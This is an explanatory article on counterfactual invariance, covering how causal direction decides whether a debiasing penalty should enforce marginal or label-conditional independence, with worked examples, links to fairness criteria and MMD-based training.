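# Counterfactual invariance and why the right debiasing penalty depends on causal direction

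## What is counterfactual invariance, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A machine-learning model is counterfactually invariant to a factor if changing that factor and leaving everything else alone would never change the model's output. For example, a tool that grades restaurant reviews is counterfactually invariant to cuisine if its grade would have been the same had the restaurant served different food and pleased the diner just as much. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formulated the property in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* to define what it means for a model to ignore something it should ignore. They also found that the right way to train such a model depends on where the data came from, and in particular on whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text.

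### The stress test

Veitch and colleagues start from a test that anyone can run on a trained model. If the phrase "tasty Mexican food" is changed to "tasty Indian food", the predicted sentiment (how favourable the text is) should not change. Practitioners call this a stress test. Part of its appeal is that it needs no correct answers, because different predictions for the two phrases are enough to show a fault.

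Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built the idea into a testing kit called CheckList. Its invariance test changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the label and counts how often the prediction changes. They used tweets about airlines to test commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as of November 2019, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Swapping one place name for another changed the prediction in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases, depending on the system, and swapping people's names did so in 2.4% to 15.1%. The two research models had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard sentiment benchmark.

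High accuracy and failed swaps can occur together because training favors any pattern that helps match the labels. A predictor is a function f that takes an input X, here the text of a review, and returns a guess at a label Y, here the sentiment. Training adjusts f until its guesses match the labels on a large set of examples. If the Mexican restaurants in those examples happen to have worse reviews, using the word "Mexican" improves the match. The usual check is accuracy on examples held back from training, but those come from the same pool and contain the same pattern, so using the word improves accuracy there too.

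Much newer models also fail the swap. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) audited sixteen open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentence templates per task, each worded so that the sentence alone settles the answer. For example, a country whose funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification should be rated "not credible" whichever country is named. But the names changed the scores, with Sweden averaging 0.62 standard deviations above the mean for all countries placed in the same sentence and North Korea 1.26 below it. Larger models showed bigger shifts than smaller ones, and instruction tuning reduced the shifts without reversing them. These scores show the direction of a bias but not how many verdicts flip, and the audit left out closed models such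 as GPT and Gemini because of the cost.

In software engineering, metamorphic tests compare a program's answers with each other instead of with a known correct answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 of these tests on three older language models, with an average failure rate of 18%. It also warns that false alarms are hard to avoid because language is ambiguous, and the new wording sometimes changes the right answer. This caveat applies to all such failure rates. Swapping words is therefore a rough test, and we need some causal vocabulary to state what it is supposed to measure.

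### Interventions, counterfactuals and the definition

A causal graph shows each variable as a dot, with an arrow from A to B if A directly influences B. The arrow describes what can happen when we intervene on a variable, which means setting its value from outside and overriding whatever normally determines it. Intervening on A can change B, but intervening on B doesn't change A. For example, heating a room changes the reading on its thermometer, but warming the thermometer in your hand doesn't heat the room.

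Association alone cannot support claims like that. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the old example of storks, whose numbers correlate with the human birth rate. Counting storks may predict births reasonably well, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate.

Let Z be the spurious factor, a variable that may influence the input but should not influence the prediction. In the restaurant example, Z is the cuisine. X(z) denotes the input that would have occurred if Z had been set to z and everything else had been left fixed. X(Mexican) is a particular diner's review of a Mexican meal, and X(Indian) is the same diner's review of an equally pleasing Indian meal. Only one of these reviews exists. The other is a counterfactual, the review the diner would have written if the cuisine had been different.

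*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes the standard three-step method for working out such answers. First we infer the background facts of the case from what happened (how pleased the diner was, how wordy they tend to be), then we change the one variable, and finally we run the causal model forward with the background facts held fixed. The result depends on the graph we assumed at the start, so the same review can have a different counterfactual if the arrows are different.

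With this notation the definition fits on one line. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that, whichever two values z and z′ of the spurious factor one compares,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost surely,

where "almost surely" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. A stress test checks this equation for a few reviews and a few values of Z. It also checks it only approximately, since swapping "Mexican" for "Indian" leaves the tacos in the review, and a diner at an Indian restaurant would probably not have ordered tacos.

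The equation has to hold for each review, not just on average. It does not require accuracy, so a predictor that answers "three stars" to every review satisfies it. A developer therefore wants the invariant risk minimiser, which is the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss (the average penalty for wrong guesses). Veitch and colleagues note that when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the condition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, a term from the fairness literature. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) documents other versions of the definition that are in use.

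Nobody can verify the equation on ordinary data, because no ordinary dataset holds both versions of the same review. Veitch and colleagues instead look for a statistical independence between the prediction and Z, which every invariant predictor must satisfy and which ordinary data can reveal. Their theorem about this independence is still in use. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing how models perform when the source of their data shifts, restates it. Which independence to look for depends on the causal graph, and reading it off the graph takes three rules.

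### When a path carries association

Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. In a causal graph, association travels between variables along paths. A path is any unbroken route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Whether a path carries association depends on the variables between its ends and on whether we condition on them. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a particular value.

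The first case is a chain, A → M → B. For example, a woman's alarm clock fails (A), so she leaves the house late (M) and misses her train (B). Failed alarms and missed trains are therefore associated. But among mornings when she left at exactly 8.20, whether the alarm failed makes no further difference to whether she caught the train, because conditioning on the middle of a chain blocks the association between its ends.

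A common cause, A ← C → B, works the same way. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a stylised example in which exercise influences both weight and heart disease, but weight does not affect heart disease. Heavier people in this example have more heart disease, but the association disappears among people who exercise equally.

A common effect, A → E ← B, reverses the rule. The path carries no association between A and B until someone conditions on E. Statisticians call E a collider because two arrowheads meet there. *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025) illustrates this with two fair coins, where E is the number of heads. The flips are independent, but among rounds with exactly one head, if one coin landed heads, the other landed tails. Conditioning on a consequence of the count has a similar effect. Suppose a lamp lights only when both coins land heads. Among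 rounds in which it stayed dark, a head on the first coin guarantees a tail on the second, while a tail on the first leaves the second at even odds.

A longer path is blocked if it is blocked at any point. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that the variables are independent. If a path is open, the variables can be associated but need not be, because the effects of two open paths can cancel.

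These rules explain how a label and a spurious factor can be correlated when neither affects the other. Let Y be the star rating that a reviewer gives a film and Z the film's genre. One possibility is confounding, in which an unobserved common cause influences both. Veitch and colleagues suggest that people who like romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than people who like horror do. The type of viewer then affects both the genre reviewed and the star rating, and the path through the viewer is open because no one recorded the type of viewer.

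The other possibility is selection, in which inclusion in the data depends on both Y and Z. Suppose that half of all horror films and half of all romantic comedies are good, and that a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many reviews, but horror films do only if they are excellent. Within the dataset, "horror" predicts a high rating, even though genre and quality are unrelated among all films. Anyone who uses the dataset conditions on inclusion, which is a common effect of genre and quality.

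### Predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects

There is still the arrow between the input and the label to settle. Veitch and colleagues use two examples that look almost alike.

An online shop wants to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review will get (Y) from its text (X). This is a causal-direction problem because shoppers read the text before voting, so the text causes the votes. The spurious factor (Z) is the review's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, and the shop doesn't want it to. Sentiment and votes can be correlated for reasons unrelated to the text. For example, books may attract warmer reviews than other goods, and book buyers may also be more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Product type would then be a common cause of sentiment and votes.

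In the film example, the task is to predict the star rating (Y) from the text of the review (X), with genre as the spurious factor. Replacing the name of the comedy actor Adam Sandler with that of the romance actor Hugh Grant in a review changes the prediction. The reviewer has an opinion first and writes the text to explain it, so the label causes the text, and the problem is anticausal. In both tasks a model takes in a review and returns a number, so the same software would work for either, and the text files don't show the causal direction.

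The distinction comes from Schölkopf and colleagues, who pointed out that machine learning often predicts causes from effects. Someone who means to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and a digit classifier infers the intention from the image. They assumed that the mechanism turning causes into effects contains no information about how often each cause occurs. It follows that extra unlabelled inputs should be useless when the inputs are causes (the causal case) and may be useful when they are effects (the anticausal case). In published results they reviewed, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven regression datasets they had classed as anticausal and usually made little difference on the nine they had classed as causal. This fits the prediction, though the numbers are small and the classification was their own judgement. Their setting also had only two variables and no hidden common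 cause. Veitch and colleagues keep the arrow between X and Y and add a third variable, Z.

For text, *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) offers the rule of thumb that whichever of X and Y came first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the other in response to it. On this view, the direction depends on how people collected the data, and the name of the task may not be enough to determine it. For example, predicting intent from text is anticausal if writers state their intent before they write, but causal if strangers read the finished text and label the intent.

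Jin and colleagues class review sentiment as anticausal, as in the film example. A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), complicates this. It argues that some reviewers settle on a rating and then justify it, while others set out the good and bad points and arrive at a rating by writing. The researchers took the text to have come first if the stars were closer to the average sentiment of all the sentences, and the rating to have come first if the stars were closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. On the review site Yelp, 56% of the reviews fitted the text-first pattern and 44% the rating-first pattern. The sorting is based on a psychological theory about how people remember experiences, and nobody asked the reviewers which came first, so I would not rely on the percentages.

 

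A set of star ratings may mix both causal directions, in which case calling it "anticausal" is an assumption about the typical reviewer.

### What an invariant predictor can use

A review X has too many features, such as topic and tone, for anyone to list how each relates to Y and Z. Veitch and colleagues divide X by causal role alone, without specifying what the features mean. X_Z^⊥ is the part that Z does not affect, which a predictor is intended to use. X_Y^⊥ is the part with no causal link to the label Y, though Z may affect it. The remainder, X_{Y∧Z}, is tied to both Y and Z.

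In the helpfulness example, a remark that the shoes run a size small could belong to the intended part, since both happy and unhappy customers might make it. A stray "great" or "awful" that doesn't affect anyone's vote would belong to X_Y^⊥. Veitch and colleagues suggest length and detail as an example of X_{Y∧Z}, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write more and readers find the longer review more helpful. In that case, sentiment influences the votes through the text.

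In the film example, the arrows run the other way, from label to text, so genre and rating both affect X_{Y∧Z}, which makes it a collider. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, seeing his name in the text creates an association between genre and rating, even if there was none before.

Most of the trouble in stress tests comes from X_Y^⊥. It has no causal connection with the label, but it is a proxy for Z, and confounding or selection can make Z a useful clue to Y. A predictor trained only for accuracy will pick up the clue. The case of X_{Y∧Z} is less clear, because detail may be a perfectly good reason to call a review helpful. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide whether such a dependence counts as spurious. They do single out one clean case, the purely spurious association, which they write as

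Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z.

The symbol ⊥ between two variables means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The condition means that once we know Z and the intended part of the input, the rest of the input adds no information about Y. The example of the enthusiastic reviewer violates this condition because the length of the review still helps predict the votes.

Intuitively, an invariant predictor uses only the intended part of the input. Lemma 3.1 of the paper makes this precise by showing that the input X has a summary, X_Z^⊥, such that the counterfactually invariant functions of X are exactly the functions of that summary. The lemma holds whenever Z is discrete, as genre and cuisine are.

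The proof is easier to follow if we picture a folder for each reviewer that holds every version of the review, one sheet per genre. The value of Z determines which sheet becomes the actual text. An invariant predictor gives the same output for every sheet in the folder, so its output can be worked out from the folder without knowing which sheet became the text. The output can also be worked out from the actual sheet alone, because that sheet is the predictor's only input. X_Z^⊥ is all the information that can be worked out from the sheet alone and also from the folder alone, so every invariant predictor depends only on X_Z^⊥. Conversely, changing Z changes the choice of sheet but not the contents of the folder, so anything computed from X_Z^⊥ stays the same.

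A "part" of the input in this sense is information, not necessarily a set of words. Suppose a satisfied reviewer would call a horror film "terrifying" and a romance "charming". A predictor that counts each word as praise in its own genre gives both versions of the review the same rating, so it is invariant even though it relies on words that depend on genre. Deleting all those words would also make the predictor invariant, but it would remove the praise.

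The graphs allow a hidden common cause of Y and Z, but assume that it doesn't also shape the intended part of the text. That assumption is doubtful in the books example. If the type of product influences both sentiment and votes, it surely also influences what the review is about, since a review of a novel mentions plot and characters whether or not the reader enjoyed it. The intended part and Z are then correlated through the product. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their paper, and say that in such cases their procedure discards more information than it needs to.

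## Why does causal direction decide which independence a good predictor shows?

In the graphs that Veitch and colleagues study, the intended part of the input can be associated with the spurious factor Z only through the label Y, so the same is true of an invariant predictor's output. If the label causes the input, conditioning on the label blocks this association. If the input causes the label, the label can be a collider, and conditioning on it can create a new association.

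### What the theorem states

Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives the result for each kind of data. If f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then:

- in an anticausal problem, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y;
- in a causal-direction problem with no selection on Y and Z, though possibly with confounding, f(X) ⊥ Z;
- in a causal-direction problem with no confounding of Y and Z, though possibly with selection, and with a purely spurious association, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

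For the film reviews, f(X) ⊥ Z would mean that horror films and romances have the same distribution of predicted ratings. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y requires this only among films with the same actual rating. A predictor that satisfies the second condition can still give horror films lower ratings on average if their actual ratings in the data are lower.

Such a condition is an independence signature. By the theorem, a predictor that fails the right test is not invariant, but passing the test does not prove invariance.

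### Tracing the paths

Lemma 3.1 shows that an invariant prediction f(X) is a function of the intended part X_Z^⊥. In the proof, we can therefore replace f(X) with X_Z^⊥ and then look for open paths between X_Z^⊥ and Z.

Take the film reviews first, where the rating causes the text. The intended part receives its arrow from Y, so a path that carries association to Z has to begin X_Z^⊥ ← Y. With confounding, the whole path is

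X_Z^⊥ ← Y ← U → Z,

where U is the hidden common cause, such as the type of viewer. With selection, it is

X_Z^⊥ ← Y → S ← Z,

where S is inclusion in the dataset. S is a collider, but everyone who uses the dataset has already conditioned on it, so the path is open. On both paths an arrow leaves Y towards the text, which means Y is not a collider and conditioning on it blocks the path. There is one more route, through the part of the text that both rating and genre affect, but that part is itself a collider and the test doesn't condition on it. The conditional independence therefore holds under confounding, selection or both at once.

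In the helpfulness example the text causes the votes, and the arrow at the start of the path turns round. With confounding, the path is

X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z.

Two arrowheads now meet at Y, so the path is blocked unless we condition on Y, and the marginal independence holds. Suppose again that books attract both warm reviews and generous voters. If a negative review has many votes, it probably isn't a book review, so its votes probably came from good content rather than generous voters. Among reviews with many votes, the negative ones will therefore have better content on average than the positive ones, even though content and sentiment are unrelated across all reviews. An invariant predictor that picks up good content will show the same difference, and it would be a mistake to train that difference away.

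With selection instead of confounding, the path is

X_Z^⊥ → Y → S ← Z.

Suppose the shop archives every positive review but keeps a negative one only if many shoppers found it helpful. Negative reviews in the archive will then have better content than positive ones, so an invariant predictor fails the marginal test. Y is now the middle of a chain. If we compare only reviews with many votes, the archive's rule no longer selects for content, and the difference disappears.

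This argument also needs the association to be purely spurious. If the enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer, more helpful review, there is a second path, X_Z^⊥ → Y ← X_{Y∧Z} ← Z, and conditioning on Y opens it. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, use the purely spurious assumption to exclude the component X_{Y∧Z}, which removes this path.

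When a causal-direction problem has both confounding and selection, neither independence follows. Conditioning on Y blocks the path through S but opens the path through U. If we don't condition on Y, both paths are open. The path through U is open because inclusion in the dataset is an effect of Y, which is a collider on that path.

Adjustment sets also explain why the label belongs in one test and not in the other. A valid adjustment set is a set of variables that an analyst can hold fixed to recover the causal effect of Z on the prediction from observational data. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* shows that an invariant prediction is independent of Z given any such set. Z has no causal effect on an invariant prediction, so a correct estimate of that effect must be zero. With confounded film data, comparing reviews that have the same rating gives the correct estimate of the effect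 of genre. With confounded helpfulness data, comparing all the reviews gives the correct estimate of the effect of sentiment, while comparing only reviews with equal votes introduces a bias. This argument also works when Z is not discrete.

### Why a useful predictor can't pass both tests

A cautious developer might hope to enforce both independences and avoid the choice. With a label that is 0 or 1, a line of algebra shows why that fails. Suppose a predictor that outputs 0 or 1 passes the conditional test. Let a be the rate at which it outputs 1 when Y = 1, and b the rate when Y = 0. Because it passes, a and b are the same for every value of Z, and so

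P(f(X) = 1 | Z = z) = b + (a − b) · P(Y = 1 | Z = z).

The predictor also passes the marginal test only if the right-hand side does not change with z. This requires either that P(Y = 1 | Z = z) is constant, so Z and the label are uncorrelated, or that a = b, so the prediction carries no information about the label.

### An anticausal example

Let the input have two features, X = (X1, X2), each 0 or 1. X1 is the intended feature and X2 is an exact copy of Z. Changing Z changes only X2, so the invariant predictors are the ones that do not depend on X2.

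In the anticausal version, Y is a fair coin flip, X1 equals Y with probability 0.75, Z equals Y with probability 0.9, and X1 and Z are independent given Y. We could read Y as a favourable rating, X1 as general praise and X2 as words that give away the genre. Predicting Y by copying X2 is right 90% of the time, and training for accuracy alone will find that rule. The invariant rule, which copies X1 instead, is right 75% of the time.

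In a hypothetical set of 2,000 such reviews, 1,000 have Z = 1. Of these, 900 have Y = 1 and 100 have Y = 0. The first group includes 675 reviews with X1 = 1 and the second includes 25, for a total of 700. Of the 1,000 reviews with Z = 0, 100 have Y = 1 and 900 have Y = 0, so the total with X1 = 1 is 75 + 225 = 300. X1 therefore fails the marginal test, because the rate of X1 = 1 is 0.70 when Z = 1 and 0.30 when Z = 0. But it passes the conditional test, because the rate is 0.75 for both values of Z among reviews with Y = 1, and 0.25 for both among those with Y = 0.

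Now suppose a developer requires the predictor to pass the marginal test. When Z = 1, a predictor can output 1 for none of the reviews, all of them, the 70% with X1 = 1 or the 30% with X1 = 0. When Z = 0, the options are the same, except that 30% of reviews have X1 = 1 and 70% have X1 = 0. The rate of 1s is the same for both values of Z only for the constant predictors, the rule "output 1 if X1 equals X2" and the reverse of that rule. X1 equals X2 in 70% of reviews whether Y is 1 or 0, so the "X1 equals X2" rule predicts Y correctly exactly half the time. It also changes its answer every time Z changes, so it fails every stress test even though its output is exactly independent of Z.

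### A causal-direction example

For the causal direction with confounding, let X1 and U be fair coins and let Z = U. The label depends on the intended feature and the hidden cause:

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4·X1 + 0.4·U.

X1 and Z are separate coin flips, so X1 is 1 at a rate of 0.50 for both values of Z and passes the marginal test. Out of 2,000 reviews, 500 have each combination of X1 and Z. With Z = 1, the label is 1 in 450 reviews with X1 = 1 and 250 with X1 = 0, so X1 is 1 in 450/700, or 0.643, of the reviews labeled 1. With Z = 0, the counts are 250 and 50, and the share is 250/300, or 0.833. The shares differ, so X1 fails the conditional test, in the direction we would expect from the story about book buyers.

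If the developer applies the conditional test here, the possible rates of predicting 1 among reviews with Y = 1 are 0, 0.357, 0.643 and 1 for Z = 1, and 0, 0.167, 0.833 and 1 for Z = 0. Only 0 and 1 appear in both lists, so only the constant predictors pass, and their accuracy is 50%. Predicting X1 is right 70% of the time, and no rule that uses both features does better.

Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the mismatched condition may fail to encourage invariance or throw away more information than necessary. Requiring marginal independence in the anticausal example does both, while requiring conditional independence in the confounded example produces an invariant but useless predictor.

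Small changes to the confounded example give the remaining causal-direction cases. In the case with selection alone, Z is a fair coin flip unrelated to anything else, P(Y = 1) = 0.3 + 0.4·X1, and the sample includes every review in which Y equals Z but only half of the others. The case with both confounding and selection applies the same selection rule to the confounded data.

| Data | Rate of X1 = 1 for Z = 1 and Z = 0 | The same, among cases with Y = 1 | Independence that X1 shows | Accuracy of X1 | Best accuracy if the other independence is required |
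|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.75 and 0.75 | Given Y | 75% | 50% |
| Causal direction, confounding | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.643 and 0.833 | Marginal | 70% | 50% |
| Causal direction, selection | 0.567 and 0.433 | 0.70 and 0.70 | Given Y | 70% | 50% |
| Causal direction, both | 0.559 and 0.441 | 0.643 and 0.833 | Neither | 68% | Not applicable |

The selection and confounding rows have the same causal direction but opposite signatures. A developer who knows that the text causes the label therefore also has to know why the label and the spurious factor are correlated.

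The confounded example also shows a gap in the theorem's wording. Suppose there is no hidden cause and X2 itself raises the chance that Y = 1, so that P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4·X1 + 0.4·X2. Every number in the confounding row stays the same. There is now no confounding, and the purely spurious condition holds automatically because X1 and Z together determine the whole input. The theorem as worded therefore implies that X1 passes the conditional test, but X1 still fails, at 0.643 against 0.833. The argument requires that no part of the input carry an effect of Z to Y, and the statistical condition can't rule out such a part if it is an exact copy of Z.

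### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Both independences were already familiar from research on fairness, where Z is a protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defined counterfactual fairness, which amounts to counterfactual invariance to Z, and contrasted it with criteria that compare groups. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of predictions in every group, which is f(X) ⊥ Z. Equality of opportunity requires that people whose true outcome is favourable receive favourable predictions at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds extends that requirement to every outcome, which is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

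Read this way, the theorem implies that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity in the causal direction with confounding, and equalized odds in the other cases it covers. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as the basic notion and use the causal graph to choose the group criterion. They leave open whether this is ethically sound. It would at least turn part of a long dispute over incompatible criteria into a question about how the data were generated.

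An example from Kusner and colleagues shows why simply hiding the protected attribute doesn't work. An insurer predicts accidents (Y) from whether a driver owns a red car (X). Aggressive drivers (U) prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race (A) also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version,

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

If the insurer sets prices with a regression on X alone, it charges that race more. A regression on X and A together gives (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which simplifies to γU, so race cancels out. The insurer therefore has to use race as an input to be counterfactually fair. This predictor satisfies both demographic parity and equality of opportunity, which is possible only because race and accidents are unrelated in this example.

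Anthis and Veitch extend the correspondence to more graphs. In one example, a tool predicts reoffending, and race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether the person commits one. The recorded label is then a collider, and counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity. If the protected attribute and the label both affect who enters the data, counterfactual fairness corresponds to equalized odds.

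Their remaining example is a bank that has repayment records only for its own customers, where financial history and the protected attribute both influence who becomes a customer. This selection directly links financial history, the intended part of the input, to the protected attribute, which the graphs of Theorem 3.2 don't allow. The criterion that applies instead is calibration, Y ⊥ Z | f(X), under which people with the same prediction repay at the same rate in every group.

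To check the correspondence, they added a simulated protected attribute to a standard dataset on income and biased the data in each of these ways. Their counterfactually fair predictor came within 0.005 of satisfying the matching criterion every time, while its gaps on the other two criteria ranged from about 0.08 to 0.82. Because they built the biases to fit the graphs, the result confirms the derivation but doesn't show how often real data fit the graphs. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) also supports the anticausal case, finding that methods for keeping a model's error stable when the link between Y and Z changes produce predictors that approximately satisfy equalized odds.

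Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, made a stronger claim, that the two notions are practically equivalent whatever the problem. They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor relies on background traits that are independent of the protected attribute, so its predictions must be independent of it too. Conversely, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define a causal model in which its output is the background trait, which makes the predictor counterfactually fair relative to that model.

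*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) is a reply by one of the researchers who defined counterfactual fairness. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest graph, where nothing confounds the protected attribute with the other inputs, but shows that the implication fails in other graphs. To argue that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, he considers a predictor that scores each person by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. With normally distributed data, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But the predictor is counterfactually fair only if each person would have had the same score in the other group, and no data can show whether they would, because nobody is observed in both groups.

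I think Silva is right about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they choose the causal model they build, and we can't use a model built to suit the predictor to learn what would have happened to a real applicant.

Where counterfactual fairness implies a group criterion, the criterion is still useful for detecting predictors that are not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in a model of university admissions without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so evidence against demographic parity is also evidence against counterfactual fairness. Admissions can fail this test even if every department treats men and women alike, because overall admission rates may differ when the two groups apply to different departments. Counterfactual fairness counts the influence of sex on the choice of department as part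 of the effect of sex.

Selection is a more general difficulty, since most fairness datasets contain only people who applied for something. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) examines law school admissions, with sex as the protected attribute. The usual causal models imply that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would have looked just like those of the women who did apply. That is plausible in a randomised trial, but in the 1950s most men who went to college would probably not have gone had they been born female, and so would have had no college grades to submit. Fawkes and colleagues prove that such a model can reproduce the true counterfactuals only if selection meets a strict balance condition. For each applicant, the chance of being in the data as a man, divided by the share of all men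 who are in it, must equal the chance of being in the data as a woman, divided by the share of all women who are in it. When selection violates this condition, a counterfactually fair predictor need not satisfy demographic parity among the applicants.

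## How is the independence enforced in training, and what happens when the wrong one is enforced?

Developers enforce an independence by measuring how far a model's predictions depart from it and adding that measurement to the training loss. Veitch and colleagues minimise

cross-entropy + λ · penalty.

Cross-entropy is a standard loss that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The penalty is zero if the chosen independence holds and positive otherwise, and λ sets its weight. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large λ makes the model satisfy the independence even if its accuracy drops sharply.

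### Comparing two groups of predictions

Suppose a model gives each film review a probability of being favourable, and we want to know whether reviews of horror films and romances get the same distribution of predictions. Comparing averages can miss a difference. If every horror review gets 0.5, while half the romance reviews get 0.1 and half get 0.9, both genres average 0.5 even though the predictions depend on genre.

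The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many averages at once. For two distributions P and Q,

MMD(P, Q) = sup over ω in Ω of (E_P[ω(A)] − E_Q[ω(B)]),

where A comes from P, B comes from Q, Ω is a set of test functions, and "sup" means the largest value that any of them can reach. In the example, the function ω(p) = (p − 0.5)² exposes the difference, because it averages 0 for horror films and 0.16 for romances. If Ω is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

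Nobody has to try the functions one by one. A kernel k(a, b) is a score for how similar two predictions are. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 to identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that depends on a number called the bandwidth. If Ω is the set of functions that this kernel generates, up to a fixed size, the largest difference has a simple formula:

MMD² = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 · (average k between P and Q).

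When predictions have the same distribution in both groups, they are on average as similar across groups as within them, so the terms cancel. For a binary predictor that outputs 1 at rate p in one group and q in the other, the formula reduces to 2(1 − k(0,1))(p − q)², which is zero exactly when p = q.

For a label and a spurious factor that are each 0 or 1, Veitch and colleagues write the two penalties as

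marginal penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1)),

conditional penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1)).

In the anticausal example, the invariant rule that copies X1 has a conditional penalty of zero, but its rates of 0.70 and 0.30 give it a marginal MMD² of 0.32(1 − k(0,1)). The useless rule "output 1 if X1 equals X2" has a marginal penalty of zero and a positive conditional penalty, because among reviews with Y = 1 its rates are 0.75 and 0.25.

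The MMD is convenient, but Veitch and colleagues note that any technique for enforcing the independence would work in principle. A common alternative is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict Z from the model's internal representation of the input, and the model is trained to make that prediction fail.

### One training step

Veitch and colleagues applied the penalties to BERT, adjusting all its parameters for each task. A single step works like this:

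1. The training program picks a minibatch of 1,024 reviews, each with its text, its label Y and its value of Z.
2. BERT reads the texts and returns a probability for every possible label, and the program takes the logarithms of these probabilities.
3. The program sorts the reviews by Z for the marginal penalty, or by both Z and Y for the conditional one.
4. It computes the Gaussian kernel, with a bandwidth of 10, for pairs of reviews within and between groups, and combines the averages into the MMD.
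5. It multiplies the result by λ, adds the cross-entropy and changes BERT's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The penalty uses log-probabilities rather than the raw scores from which the model calculates them. Adding the same constant to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a penalty on raw scores could react to a difference that has no effect on the prediction. The experiments repeat the whole training run for values of the penalty weight λ between 0 and 128. Z is used only during training, so the finished model needs just the text.

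Step 3 is harder for the conditional penalty because it requires dividing the batch into more groups. In the main experiments of Veitch and colleagues, Y and Z agree in 30% of the training reviews, so a batch of 1,024 has about 154 reviews in each of the two groups where they agree and 358 in each of the two where they disagree, which is plenty. But if Y and Z agreed in 90% of cases and the batch held 64 reviews, each disagreeing group would have about three, and an average over three predictions is mostly noise. The conditional penalty is therefore hardest to estimate when the spurious correlation is strong and developers most need the penalty.

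### Reweighting the data

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, found a way to use the marginal penalty in an anticausal problem. They give each training example the weight

u(y, z) = P(Y = y) · P(Z = z) / P(Y = y, Z = z).

The numerator of each weight is how often the combination of Y and Z would occur if the two were independent, and the denominator is how often it does occur. The weights make rare combinations count more and common ones less, so that the label and the spurious factor are independent in the weighted data. In an anticausal problem, the intended part of the input is associated with Z only through Y, so an invariant predictor also passes the marginal test once the weights have removed the association between Y and Z.

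In the anticausal example, Y and Z agree in 90% of the 2,000 reviews. Each agreeing combination has a probability of 0.45, so its weight is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Each disagreeing combination has a probability of 0.05, so its weight is 0.25/0.05, or 5.

Among the reviews with Z = 1, 675 have Y = 1 and X1 = 1, and 25 have Y = 0 and X1 = 1. After weighting, they count as 375 and 125, a total of 500 out of 1,000. Among the reviews with Z = 0, the 75 with Y = 1 and X1 = 1 count as 375, and the 225 with Y = 0 and X1 = 1 count as 125, so the total is again 500 out of 1,000. The weighted rate of X1 = 1 is therefore 0.50 for both values of Z.

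Copying X1 is still right 75% of the time in the weighted data, while copying X2 is now right only 50% of the time. The rule "output 1 if X1 equals X2" still passes the marginal test, but copying X1 now passes too and has a lower loss.

The penalty is still useful even though weighting alone makes the shortcut worthless, because weighted estimates are noisy. In the example, 200 disagreeing reviews carry half of the total weight, and by a standard formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) the 2,000 reviews are equivalent to only 720 equally weighted ones. With so few effective examples, a flexible model may still pick up accidental patterns involving Z, and the penalty discourages this.

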